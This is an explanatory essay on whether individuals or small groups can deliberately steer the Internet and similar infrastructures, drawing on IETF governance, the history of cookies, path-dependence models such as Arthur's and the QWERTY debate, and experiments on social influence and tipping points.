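# Can individuals or small groups steer large technical infrastructures such as the Internet?

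## What steering the Internet would mean, and who runs it

The Internet is a worldwide system of independently run networks that exchange data by common rules. Millions of organisations build and use it, and nobody owns the whole. Whether one person or a small group can deliberately change its course matters to engineers and regulators. It also matters to people who choose their work by its effect on the long-term future, because technical rules can stay in force for a very long time. The present form of the Internet Protocol, which computers use to address and forward data, dates from September 1981. Engineers standardised a successor in 1998, but Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) report in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, a comparison of Internet protocols with newer ones for AI agents, that it still serves only about half of Internet users. Choosing such rules well might do good for decades, but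 people who only appear to choose them would do better to work on something else.

### Four tests

Someone steers a large technical system such as the Internet when they make it differ from how it would have been without them. The difference must be in the direction they intended, it must last, and it must be large enough to matter to the system as a whole.

Philosophers who study the long-term future have a formal version of most of this. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value of an event into three factors. Significance is the average value, per unit of time, of the state of affairs that the event brings about. Persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the share of that duration for which the event deserves the credit, because the state would not otherwise have existed. The three multiply:

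change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

If any factor is close to zero, the product is too. An invention's fame is therefore poor evidence of its inventor's influence, because fame reflects significance but not contingency.

The framework has no term for intention. MacAskill and colleagues built it to estimate the value of events, including accidents, which can be very valuable. But someone deciding what to attempt has little reason to try for an effect that could just as easily turn out the opposite.

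Engineers at Netscape, the company behind an early browser, had a large effect on privacy across the Web that they did not intend. It came from cookies, the small records by which a website recognises a returning visitor. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* (Shah and Kesan, 2001) recounts how Netscape added them in a hurry to make online shopping workable. Until then a web server had no memory of its visitors, so a shop could not keep track of a basket of two items. Netscape intended that only the site a person was visiting could read or write a cookie, but its specification let any component of a page set one, including a banner from another company. Advertising firms with banners on many sites could then follow a person from site to site and assemble a profile.

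### Replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing. Suppose an inventor releases a protocol that stays in use for forty years, but a rival would have released the same design two years later. The inventor made the design available only two years earlier, so contingency is 2/40, or 5 per cent.

The calculation changes if the rival's design was different and whichever came first would have locked in, meaning that switching costs and the mass of existing users would have kept it in place even if people came to prefer the other. Suppose the rival's version encrypted all traffic and the inventor's did not. A two-year head start then determines whether forty years of messages are sent unencrypted, and the contingency of that one feature is close to 100 per cent. The inventor's credit (or blame) still covers only the features on which the two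 designs differ, because either design would have let the machines communicate.

So judging replaceability requires knowing whether a rival was close behind and whether the rival's version differed in a way that would have lasted. Historians can often document the rival, but they can only guess at the lasting differences, so confident claims either way deserve some suspicion.

### Blocking and breaking

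Steering differs from blocking, which means preventing a change that others want, and from breaking, which means stopping all or part of the system from working.

In November 1988 a graduate student disrupted the Internet with a single program, but gained no say over what its engineers built next. Robert Morris, who was studying at Cornell, released a self-replicating program that disabled over 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of all those then connected. Bucknall and colleagues treat the episode as a watershed because it exposed how much the young network's security depended on trust among academics. Even so, secure protocols continued to spread slowly for decades.

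Blocking is closer to steering. A person who permanently stops a harmful protocol has changed the outcome, perhaps just as they intended. But blocking only removes an option, and other people choose what replaces it. An engineer might block ten proposals and still be unable to get an eleventh adopted, so a record of successful vetoes is weak evidence that someone can steer.

### From the cable to the platform

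A protocol is a set of rules by which machines exchange data. A standard is a published specification that independent makers follow so that their products work together. An implementation is the software or hardware that carries out a specification, and an implementer is the company or project that builds it. Internet protocols come in layers, each relying on the one beneath.

The Internet's bottom layer consists of cables and radio links, and the networks that companies, universities and governments run over them. The next layer up handles addressing and routing. The Internet Protocol gives connected machines numerical addresses and carries data in packets, small pieces that may travel by different paths. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, so that packets can pass from one network to another. Each network that relays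 an announcement adds its own identifying number to it. If a network's number is already there, it ignores the announcement, because the route would run in a circle. *The myth of the decentralised internet* (Mathew, 2016) put the number of networks joined in this way at over 55,000.

Transport protocols sit above routing. The oldest in general use, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), reassembles packets into a complete, ordered stream. Engineers usually name it together with the layer below, as TCP/IP. The Web runs on top of transport. A browser looks up a site's name in the Domain Name System, a directory that turns names into addresses, and then requests the page using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). Platforms such as search engines, social networks and app stores form the top layer, which is what most people mean by the Internet.

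Power over one layer of the Internet does not bring power over the next. A browser maker can change how pages load, for example, but that does not let it redirect traffic as a network operator can.

### Who decides what

Most of the protocols in the middle layers come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986. It has no members, and anyone may join its mailing lists and argue. The IETF counts over 7,000 participants a year, who post to a list, attend a meeting or write a document. It treats all of them as individuals, even those whose employers pay them to take part. Every proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may write. A working group of volunteers with a defined task may then adopt the draft and revise it on its mailing list until a steering group of senior engineers approves it for publication as a Request for Comments (RFC).

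IETF working groups decide by what the IETF calls rough consensus, which the group's chair declares without a vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a chair should weigh objections and not count heads. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal because a hum is hard to count. If a few engineers point out that a protocol will congest the network and nobody answers them, there is no consensus, even if a hundred others call the document ready. If a handful of experts have answered an objection and the objector then recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it on the mailing list, the chair may still find rough consensus, subject to appeal. A lone participant can therefore hold up a decision with a technical objection that nobody has answered, but not by repeating "No!" over and over. Resnick was describing an ideal, and he wrote because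 he saw practice drifting towards something hard to distinguish from majority voting.

The IETF's leaders are appointed by a committee of ten contributors, drawn by lot to serve for a year. The committee fills the steering group and the Internet Architecture Board, which sets long-term technical direction. Attending three of the last five meetings is one way to qualify for the draw. Twenty participants who qualify can petition to remove a leader, and a recall committee, also drawn by lot, then decides by a three-quarters majority. The lottery makes it hard for any one faction to plan a capture of the leadership, but it doesn't help people who can't afford to take part.

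The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the standards for web pages, is made up of organisations that pay fees to belong. Its working groups seek consensus, and the members review a finished specification before the W3C recommends it for use. Shah and Kesan found that members' wishes strongly influence what a consortium builds. In 1995, while the US Congress was considering a law against indecent material online, the W3C developed the Platform for Internet Content Selection, a labelling system that let software filter pages. Its members wanted to head off regulation, and the design helped them do that, but it gave nobody a lasting economic reason to use the labels.

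Somebody has to keep a list of the Internet's names and numbers, because two networks cannot safely use the same address. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the top of the naming system, including which new endings may join .com and .org. Councils of registries, businesses and user groups work out most of the policies its board acts on, and a committee of governments advises it. ICANN also passes large blocks of addresses to five regional Internet registries that together cover the world. Each registry allots addresses and network numbers to operators in its region, under policies it settles by open discussion. Operators may ignore the IETF's documents, but they have to deal with this registry system if they want globally recognised addresses.

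The remaining decisions are made by parties that these bodies do not control. Network operators choose their equipment, their routes and which other networks they connect to. Browser makers choose which features to build and what the default settings are. Platforms set the terms for everyone who reaches an audience through them. Governments have no formal role in the IETF, but they can pass laws that bind the operators and companies within their jurisdiction.

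### Publishing is not adopting

Internet standards are voluntary. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do a thing, for those who wish to do it, and disclaims any attempt to mandate or police its use. An RFC can even describe a protocol that no one runs, although the IETF's motto includes "running code". *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, generally requires neither implementation nor operating experience before a specification becomes a Proposed Standard, the entry grade. Only the higher grade, Internet Standard, requires both.

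The IETF, the Internet's main standards body, saw the privacy problem with cookies, and in October 2000 it published a standard that required browsers to refuse, by default, cookies from companies other than the site being viewed. Lou Montulli, who had helped invent cookies at Netscape, co-wrote the standard. A year later, as Shah and Kesan observed, the newest browsers from both Netscape and Microsoft still accepted these cookies by default, and the advertising firms that depended on them were lobbying for milder remedies. The browser makers controlled the default, and they left it unchanged even though the IETF and a co-inventor of cookies had publicly agreed on the fix.

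Network operators have the same freedom. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the main American research network, NSFNET, had a single backbone, whose managers kept a database of valid routes. The backbone and the regional networks filtered out any announcement that did not match the database, so a new network's connection took effect only once its details were listed there. Commercial providers replaced the backbone in 1995. A public successor to the database already existed, but its managers did not control a point through which all traffic had to pass. Many providers declined to fill it in, and the records became incomplete and unreliable. Mathew learned from interviews that some providers did not want competitors to see who their customers were. He concludes that power over the Internet was now divided among the registries, the IETF, national regulators, and a few tens of very large networks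 on which the smaller ones rely.

The word "voluntary" can also hide the power of those who write a specification. Once nearly everyone uses a protocol, an implementer who departs from it can no longer communicate with the rest, so the specification's writers have real power over the products built on it, even without formal authority, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. That power comes from the protocol's existing users, and official backing does not easily make up for a lack of them. In the 1980s the European Community, the national telephone administrations and large vendors such as IBM endorsed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP developed by formal international standards committees. But universities and research laboratories were already using TCP/IP, and their numbers were growing fast. By the early 1990s many of the committees drafting OSI were coordinating their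 work by email that ran over TCP/IP.

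## What theories of path dependence say about small pushes

TCP/IP beat OSI partly because universities were already using it. In the 1980s economists began to model contests like this, where each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. They call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, some of them small. If the Internet's protocols were adopted this way, a person who acted at the right moment might have had a large influence, and the models let us calculate how large and under what conditions.

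### A race between two technologies

The best-known model is by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, began with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't care which side they use, as long as most others use it too. After some early disorder, one side gets ahead by chance, the remaining drivers adopt it, and everyone drives on that side from then on. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. It was published as Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

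In the full model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer A while half prefer B. Each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and never switches. Suppose the preference is worth 10 units and each existing user of a technology adds 1 unit to its value.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
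|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + users of A | users of B |
| Prefers B | users of A | 10 + users of B |

A's lead is the number of its users minus the number of B's. While the lead is small, everyone follows their own taste, so it rises or falls by one with equal probability. If A gets 10 ahead, an adopter who prefers B would gain 10 by following her taste but lose 10 by joining the smaller network. If ties go to the leader, she chooses A, which raises the lead to 11, and everyone after her chooses A too. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets 10 ahead. Arthur showed that one of the two is certain to get that far ahead eventually, and with these numbers it takes 100 adopters on average.

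Lock-in happens here because a technology's benefits grow as more people use it. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once builders have used up the good dam sites. Adopters then turn to whichever option has fewer users, and the market settles near an even split regardless of what the first few people chose. Arthur also noted that two technologies can coexist if the benefit of extra users levels off early enough.

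### What one adopter is worth

The standard mathematics of coin-toss gambling gives each side's chances. With barriers at a lead of 10 either way, A wins with probability

(10 + d) / 20

When A and B start level, A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one extra early user raises that to 55 per cent. Persuading someone who was about to choose B to choose A instead shifts the lead by two, so A's chance becomes 55 per cent instead of 45. At a level start, this takes an incentive of only about 10 units, enough to offset the person's preference for B.

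In this model, every adopter before lock-in shifts the odds by the same five points, however late they adopt. But each adopter's influence is limited, because the outcome is the sum of about a hundred such shifts in both directions. Once the lead reaches a barrier, later adopters have no influence.

Subsidies must be much larger after lock-in. Suppose A leads by 1,000. A newcomer who prefers B would gain 10 from her taste but lose 1,000 from the smaller network, so she would need a subsidy of 990 to choose B. Paying only the people who prefer B would stop A's lead from growing on average, but it wouldn't close the gap, because the other half of newcomers would still choose A. A sponsor would have to pay them too, starting at 1,010 each. Reducing the lead from 1,000 to 9, where newcomers would again choose according to taste, would cost about 500,000 units, and A would still have a 95 per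 cent chance of winning. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the market towards it at the outset, and that this works best when the favourite is already close to locking in.

These results depend on numbers that someone trying to influence the outcome rarely knows. If a taste counts for as much as 1,000 users instead of 10, the barriers move out to 1,000 and one extra user raises A's chances from 50 per cent to 50.05. The balance of tastes matters even more. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical treatment of the 1989 article, extends the analysis to populations in which most people prefer the same technology. If 60 per cent of newcomers prefer B and the barriers are at 10, A's chances from a level start are 1.7 per cent, and one extra user raises them only to 2.6. A would need a head start of nine users to become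 the favourite, so a single early adopter has much influence only when the race is already nearly even.

### An urn in place of a race

Influence over a real technology probably fades gradually, and a simpler model, the Pólya urn, describes that case. The urn holds red and white balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each colour's chance of gaining the next ball equals its current share of the balls.

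In such an urn the expected final share of red equals the present share. With N balls, half of them red, one extra red ball raises the share from 1/2 to (N/2 + 1)/(N + 1), a gain of

1 / (2(N + 1))

With two balls in the urn that is 16.7 percentage points. With 1,000 balls it is 0.05.

Even the large early push gives little control. With two red balls and one white, the expected final share of red is two-thirds, but the actual share could be anything, and red ends up in the minority one time in four. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, the final share will almost certainly be within a few points of a half, and an extra ball hardly matters. An extra ball therefore has the most effect early on, when the final share is hardest to predict.

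The simple urn need not produce a single winner, because each colour's share can settle at any level. But Arthur and two mathematicians proved that when the returns to being ahead grow without limit, one colour ends up with nearly all the balls. The economic historian Paul David relied on that theorem when he used the urn to explain how an entire industry came to share one keyboard layout.

### The typewriter keyboard

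David (1985) asked in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard spells QWERTY. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, first arranged his typewriter's keys in alphabetical order, then spent six years rearranging them because the metal bars that carried the type kept clashing and jamming. Mechanics at the arms maker Remington, which took over manufacture in 1873, finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 of these typewriters. Rivals soon built typewriters without these bars, and some used the Ideal layout, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

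David's explanation starts with touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s. Its early teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard, and a typist's memory of the keys was useful only on a machine with the same layout. Typists therefore had more reason to learn QWERTY as more offices bought QWERTY machines, and offices had more reason to buy them as more typists learned the layout. Because typists found it hard to unlearn a layout and manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David calls these conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment, and he thought they had together locked the industry into "the wrong system".

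In 1932, August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and a co-inventor patented a keyboard layout meant to improve on QWERTY. US Navy experiments in the 1940s seemed to show that retraining a group of typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

In David's account, nobody set out to make QWERTY the standard keyboard. Sholes wanted to keep the typewriter from jamming, and Remington wanted to sell machines. Dvorak did try to change the standard deliberately, but David describes forty years of frustration that lasted until Dvorak's death in 1975.

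### Was QWERTY worse?

Another possible explanation for Dvorak's failure is that his keyboard was not much better. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is the inferior layout. They described their search for the Navy report in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason. Major libraries and the National Archives could not produce a copy, and the two economists finally located one with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts.

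The report described 14 typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the Navy compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group, which hid much of the QWERTY typists' early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis worked out that averaging the first four tests had by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also learned that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who held the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war.

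In the mid-1950s the US General Services Administration commissioned a more careful test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak layout. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training.

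Later studies are consistent with a small Dvorak advantage. After 104 hours of retraining on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 per cent faster than they had been on QWERTY, but the study had no comparison group who spent those hours on QWERTY. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both layouts and measured a 4 per cent advantage for Dvorak. If that held for ordinary text, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would need another 2,500 hours of typing to recover the time. Few adults would bother, but a child learning to type has nothing to unlearn and would keep the whole 4 per cent. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that if the world did lock in the wrong keyboard, the loss has been small.

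Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed that QWERTY had won by luck. Popular histories emphasize a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, which a Remington user won, supposedly because he was the only touch typist of his day. Liebowitz and Margolis found in old newspapers that such contests were common and that users of other machines won some. In February 1889, *The New York Times* reported that a man had typed 142 words a minute for five minutes at a demonstration in Brooklyn, using a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. If QWERTY beat strong rivals on merit, whoever first brought it to market may have made little difference.

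### Would someone profit from breaking a bad lock-in?

The critics' general argument doesn't depend on the typewriter example. In *An Overview of Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1997) separate three claims that writers on the subject tend to confuse. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects, which may do no harm. In the second degree, people come to regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third degree, people missed a better outcome that was known and attainable. Only third-degree cases count as market failures, and Margolis and Liebowitz doubt that markets leave many of them uncorrected.

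Margolis and Liebowitz examine a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 article. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 20 to each user once it has 100 users. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but 34 with 100 users. The first adopter takes A, the rest follow, and a hundred people end up with 20 each when they could have had 34. Margolis and Liebowitz object that such a gap is an opportunity for profit. Someone who owned B could offer discounts to its first users and charge more later. In this example, discounts totalling about 63 units would carry B through its first 20 adopters, after which people would choose it without a discount, and the hundred users would gain 1,400 in total. If the owner of B waited until A had 100 users, the discounts needed to win over newcomers would come to about 435.

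Their main real-world example is video recorders. Sony's Betamax format reached the market two years before its rival VHS, and in a simple model of lock-in that head start would have been enough for Betamax to win. But the first Betamax tapes ran for only an hour, too short for a film or a football game. VHS tapes were larger and ran longer, and buyers switched to VHS.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the profit argument is circular, because it assumes that markets would correct any failure and then treats the absence of a correction as proof that nothing had failed. Another economic historian, Deirdre McCloskey, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists would not adopt a better keyboard if one existed. David answered that a firm considers only whether switching would pay for itself, given the existing typists and machines, not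 whether everyone would be better off had the industry taken another path. He also objected that the critics expected believers in path dependence to measure the losses but simply assumed, themselves, that the losses were small.

Both sides have a point, and which one applies depends on whether anyone owns the technology. Sony's rivals could profit from a better tape because they sold the machines that played it. Nobody owns TCP/IP, and a company that paid the whole world to adopt a better replacement would have trouble profiting from the switch. Margolis and Liebowitz suggest that the users of an unowned technology could agree among themselves to switch. That is plausible for ten firms but much less so for millions of organisations. They also accept that inferior arrangements can last a long time where nobody owns the alternatives. They therefore offer the least reassurance about shared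 protocols, where a bad early choice might survive for decades even if they are right about keyboards.

Their test is also whether society ended up poorer than it could have been, while a person who wants to steer only needs the outcome to be different. First-degree path dependence is enough for that. An economist might see no loss if an unencrypted protocol beat an encrypted one that was no faster or cheaper, but whoever tipped that choice would have changed something important.

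More recent work on the keyboard supports parts of both accounts. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and simple computer searches to test popular claims about QWERTY's origins, and the results favoured David. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as AZERTY, had been highly efficient solutions to the needs and technical problems of their own settings. These findings are compatible because a layout can be a good solution to jamming typebars and still be used on laptops for historical reasons.

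### Critical mass

Arthur's adopters must choose one technology or the other, but people can often decline both. A technology may then fail because nobody wants to go first. Suppose a new messaging protocol costs each user 50 to install and brings a benefit of 1 from every other person who has it. A newcomer will install it only if more than 50 people already have, a threshold called the critical mass. A sponsor who covered everyone's losses up to that point would spend 1,275 and could then stop, however many people eventually used the protocol.

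That leverage comes from the assumption that all users are equally valuable. Most people care only whether their own friends or business partners can receive their messages, so a protocol has to reach critical mass in one circle after another, and its sponsor has to pay each time.

People also differ in how many others must act before they join in. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 in which one person will act alone, another will act once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person starts and everyone follows. If the person who was waiting for one other is replaced by somebody who waits for two, the first person acts and nobody joins in, even though the two crowds are nearly identical.

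A single outsider who joined the second crowd would set off all the rest. That is about the largest effect a small push can have, but it requires a gap in the sequence that is exactly one person wide. If nobody's threshold lies between 40 and 59, participation stops at 40, and it takes 20 more people acting together to restart it. An organiser usually sees only how many have joined so far and has to guess what the others are waiting for. (Laboratory experiments have tested how real groups respond to such pushes.)

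Replacing a technology that already works is harder than starting from nothing. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an annotated reading list, points out that staying with an old technology is an equilibrium unless users would gain more from the new one than they would lose by switching. No user benefits by switching alone, even though all of them might benefit by switching together. Engineers who want networks to adopt IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, have faced this problem since the 1990s.

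If everybody believes that a protocol will win, early adopters don't mind that it is still small, and their adoption makes the belief true. Margolis and Liebowitz see foresight as a protection against lock-in to a worse technology, because people who expect the better one to win will choose it from the start. Arthur concluded instead that rational expectations can make lock-in worse. Each may be right about a different situation. Foresight helps if people can tell which technology is better, but if they can only guess which one others will choose, a slight early lead or a confident announcement may be enough to determine which one wins. A well-known company or a respected engineer can make such an announcement convincing, but most individuals cannot.

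### Acting before the effects are known

Having a large effect on a technology early is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the effect will be good. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) centres on this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are plain, the economy relies on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Cookies are a good example. Netscape's engineers could have restricted them with a few lines in a specification before anybody had built a business on tracking, but by the time the IETF tried, advertisers depended on them.

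Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct, since foresight would often fail. An early designer can sometimes follow this advice by leaving room for later changes. For instance, the designers of the Internet Protocol put a version number at the start of every packet so that machines could distinguish an old format from a new one. That made a successor technically possible, but it didn't make it easier to persuade network operators to install one.

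The American historian Thomas Hughes studied how that cost builds up. He argued that society can readily influence a technical system while it is young, but that a mature system does more to shape society. He called what the system acquires technological momentum, which comes from people and organisations as well as equipment. The German chemical company BASF learned to run reactions with hydrogen at very high pressure in order to make ammonia, and it expanded this work greatly during the First World War. Afterwards it had huge plants and hundreds of specialists who needed work, so it turned to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell without support. In December 1933 the firm, by then part of IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the new Nazi government, an outcome that none of the early decisions about ammonia had been aimed at.

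Hughes thought a strong enough shock, such as the oil embargo of 1973, could overcome momentum and deflect even a system as large as the American car industry. David, in his reply to his critics, similarly treats the single moment of lock-in as a simplification and describes real history as a succession of turning points. Antonelli (1997), in *The economics of path-dependence in industrial organization*, defines path dependence so that later action can modify the consequences of small events, but only to a limited extent. A person who misses the first opportunity may therefore get another, though changing the system will probably be harder by then.

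The person who pushes has no special knowledge in any of these models. Arthur defined small events as those too fine for an observer of the market to see. That observer knows everyone's tastes and payoffs but still cannot predict the winner. David's definition of a historical accident includes even deliberate acts, provided that whoever made the decisive choice gave little weight to the consequences that later mattered. The standard examples of path dependence are thus largely cases in which somebody had a great effect without steering the outcome.

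Arthur's model can easily be extended to include poor foresight. Suppose a person can raise their chosen technology's chance of winning by five percentage points, and has a probability p of having chosen the better of two technologies. On average, they change the better technology's chance by 5 × (2p − 1) points. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time therefore raises it by one point on average, while someone who is guessing has no average effect, however early they act.

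Whether someone should wait and learn more before pushing depends on which model is closer to the truth. In Arthur's race, a late push has as much effect as an early one while the lead stays inside the barriers, so a person could watch both technologies in use and act once their faults became visible. In the urn, a push has less effect the later it comes. The effect of an extra ball falls from 16.7 points when there are two balls to 2.4 when there are 20. Someone who starts out 60 per cent sure which technology is better should therefore expect to achieve more by pushing immediately than by waiting until there are 20 balls, even if waiting would make them certain.

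## Experiments on whether a few people can move a larger group

A real technology spreads only once, so nobody can rerun the 1880s to see whether another keyboard might have won. In an experiment, researchers can run the same contest several times with different people and compare the results. They can also try to influence some groups and leave others alone, which is the most direct way to learn whether the attempt changed anything.

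### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music market where visitors could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers drew 14,341 people to it, mostly from a website for teenagers. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world offered the same songs, and every count began at zero.

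The researchers measured a song's quality only by how often visitors who saw no counts downloaded it. In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among these visitors. Songs also fared differently from world to world. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both the gap and the differences between worlds grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them randomly in a grid.

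As in the Pólya urn, unplanned early choices influenced the final shares. Similar audiences made different songs into hits, so even a promoter who knew everything about the songs and the listeners could not have named the winners in advance. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than in their experiment, where participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs.

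### A false lead

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, two of the same researchers, Salganik and Watts (2008), tried to make less popular songs succeed. They ran a market with 12,207 participants and, in two worlds, inverted the popularity list after an initial period. The most popular song swapped download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on through 24 pairs. The false counts increased downloads of the weaker songs.

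In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the data and found that that advantage was already shrinking when the experiment ended. In 20 of the 24 pairs the swap had favoured the worse song, and in all 20 the better song gained ground afterwards. The song moved from first place to last had the largest disadvantage to overcome. Among the later half of the participants, it drew 99 downloads in one world, against 58 for the song that had replaced it at the top, and 75 against 74 in the other. Van de Rijt counts both as recoveries, although the second is effectively a tie.

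He explains the recovery by pointing out that a lead lasts only if the proportion of newcomers who choose the leader is at least as large as the leader's present share. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose song A if left alone, but by accident 95 per cent of the early visitors chose it. If newcomers compromise halfway between their own tastes and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them choose A. Once there are as many newcomers as early visitors, A's share has fallen to 75 per cent, so only 45 per cent of the next people choose it. If everyone keeps compromising like this, A's share drifts back towards 15 per cent.

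Van de Rijt also looked for this drift in the 2006 experiments, where nobody had falsified the counts. He compared the order of the songs in each world with their order among independent visitors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical. The averages over the eight worlds are:

| How the site showed the songs | First half of downloads | Second half | Second half if visitors had ignored the counts |
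|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| In order of downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Early accidents had almost no effect by the end of the grid experiment, but a clear gap remained in the sorted-list experiment, where the correlation fell in one world. Van de Rijt considers the correction nearly complete in both experiments, though the sorted-list results support this less strongly than the grid results do.

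To see where such a process ends, he recruited 5,068 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two film stars running for president. When people chose on their own, between 31 and 41 per cent picked the less popular option. He then displayed false counts that gave this option about 93 per cent of the votes, with 100 or more invented votes for it and fewer than ten against. The first hundred people to see these counts picked it about half the time, and in all seven cases it eventually lost its majority.

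When van de Rijt restricted what people could find, the weaker option did take over in two of the seven cases. Participants could see only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked, and if both had picked the same thing, the computer recorded that choice for them. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, had found something similar in the original music data: the counts influenced which songs people played, but not which ones they downloaded after listening. Deciding what people get to try therefore looks like a stronger form of influence than telling them what is popular, and most individuals, unlike a search engine or an app store, don't have it.

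A single dissenter can make people less likely to go along with an otherwise unanimous group. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several of his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the error 37 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the time when one other person gave the right answer. However, the right answer in Asch's experiments was obvious, which is rarely the case when engineers argue about the future of a protocol.

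The self-correction found in these studies also depends on the fact that a song or wallpaper is just as enjoyable if nobody else chooses it. Protocols lack this feature, and Van de Rijt explicitly excludes technologies that become more valuable as they spread, along with cases where other people punish deviation.

### A committed minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had 194 people play a naming game in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random, showed both the same photograph of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. If the names matched, both players earned money; otherwise, both lost some. Players didn't know how large their group was or who they were playing with. Every group soon settled on a name.

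The researchers then had accomplices in each group begin using a different name and never switch back. In the five groups where accomplices made up less than a quarter of the players, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups with a larger minority, most people switched, and in some groups everyone did. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent of its group and the smallest to succeed was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, adding a single accomplice was enough to turn failure into success.

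A quarter can be enough because people respond to what they have seen recently. Centola and colleagues could predict about 80 per cent of the players' choices by assuming that each player used the name most common among roughly their last 12 partners. If the minority makes up a quarter of the group, the chance that at least seven of a player's last 12 partners belong to it is about 1.4 per cent. If it makes up a fifth, the chance is 0.4 per cent. A player who meets that many switches to the minority's name for a while, so others see that name more often. When the minority is large enough, players switch to its name faster than they switch back.

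Ten groups are too few to fix the threshold exactly, and Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Their computer model puts it at about 24.2 per cent when people remember 12 encounters and about 40 per cent when they remember 100. The threshold also depends on how much people value each option. In *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that a minority of less than 10 per cent could establish a new convention in the model when people valued it twice as much as the old one. A person with a clearly better proposal therefore needs far fewer allies than someone whose proposal is merely different.

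These thresholds are shares of the population, and in the model the required share hardly changes between 1,000 people and 100,000, so the required number rises from 242 to 24,200. A quarter of the 55,000 Internet networks that Mathew counted would be more than 13,000, which is too many to call a small group. When each person in the model had only ten contacts, the threshold fell slightly but stayed above 20 per cent.

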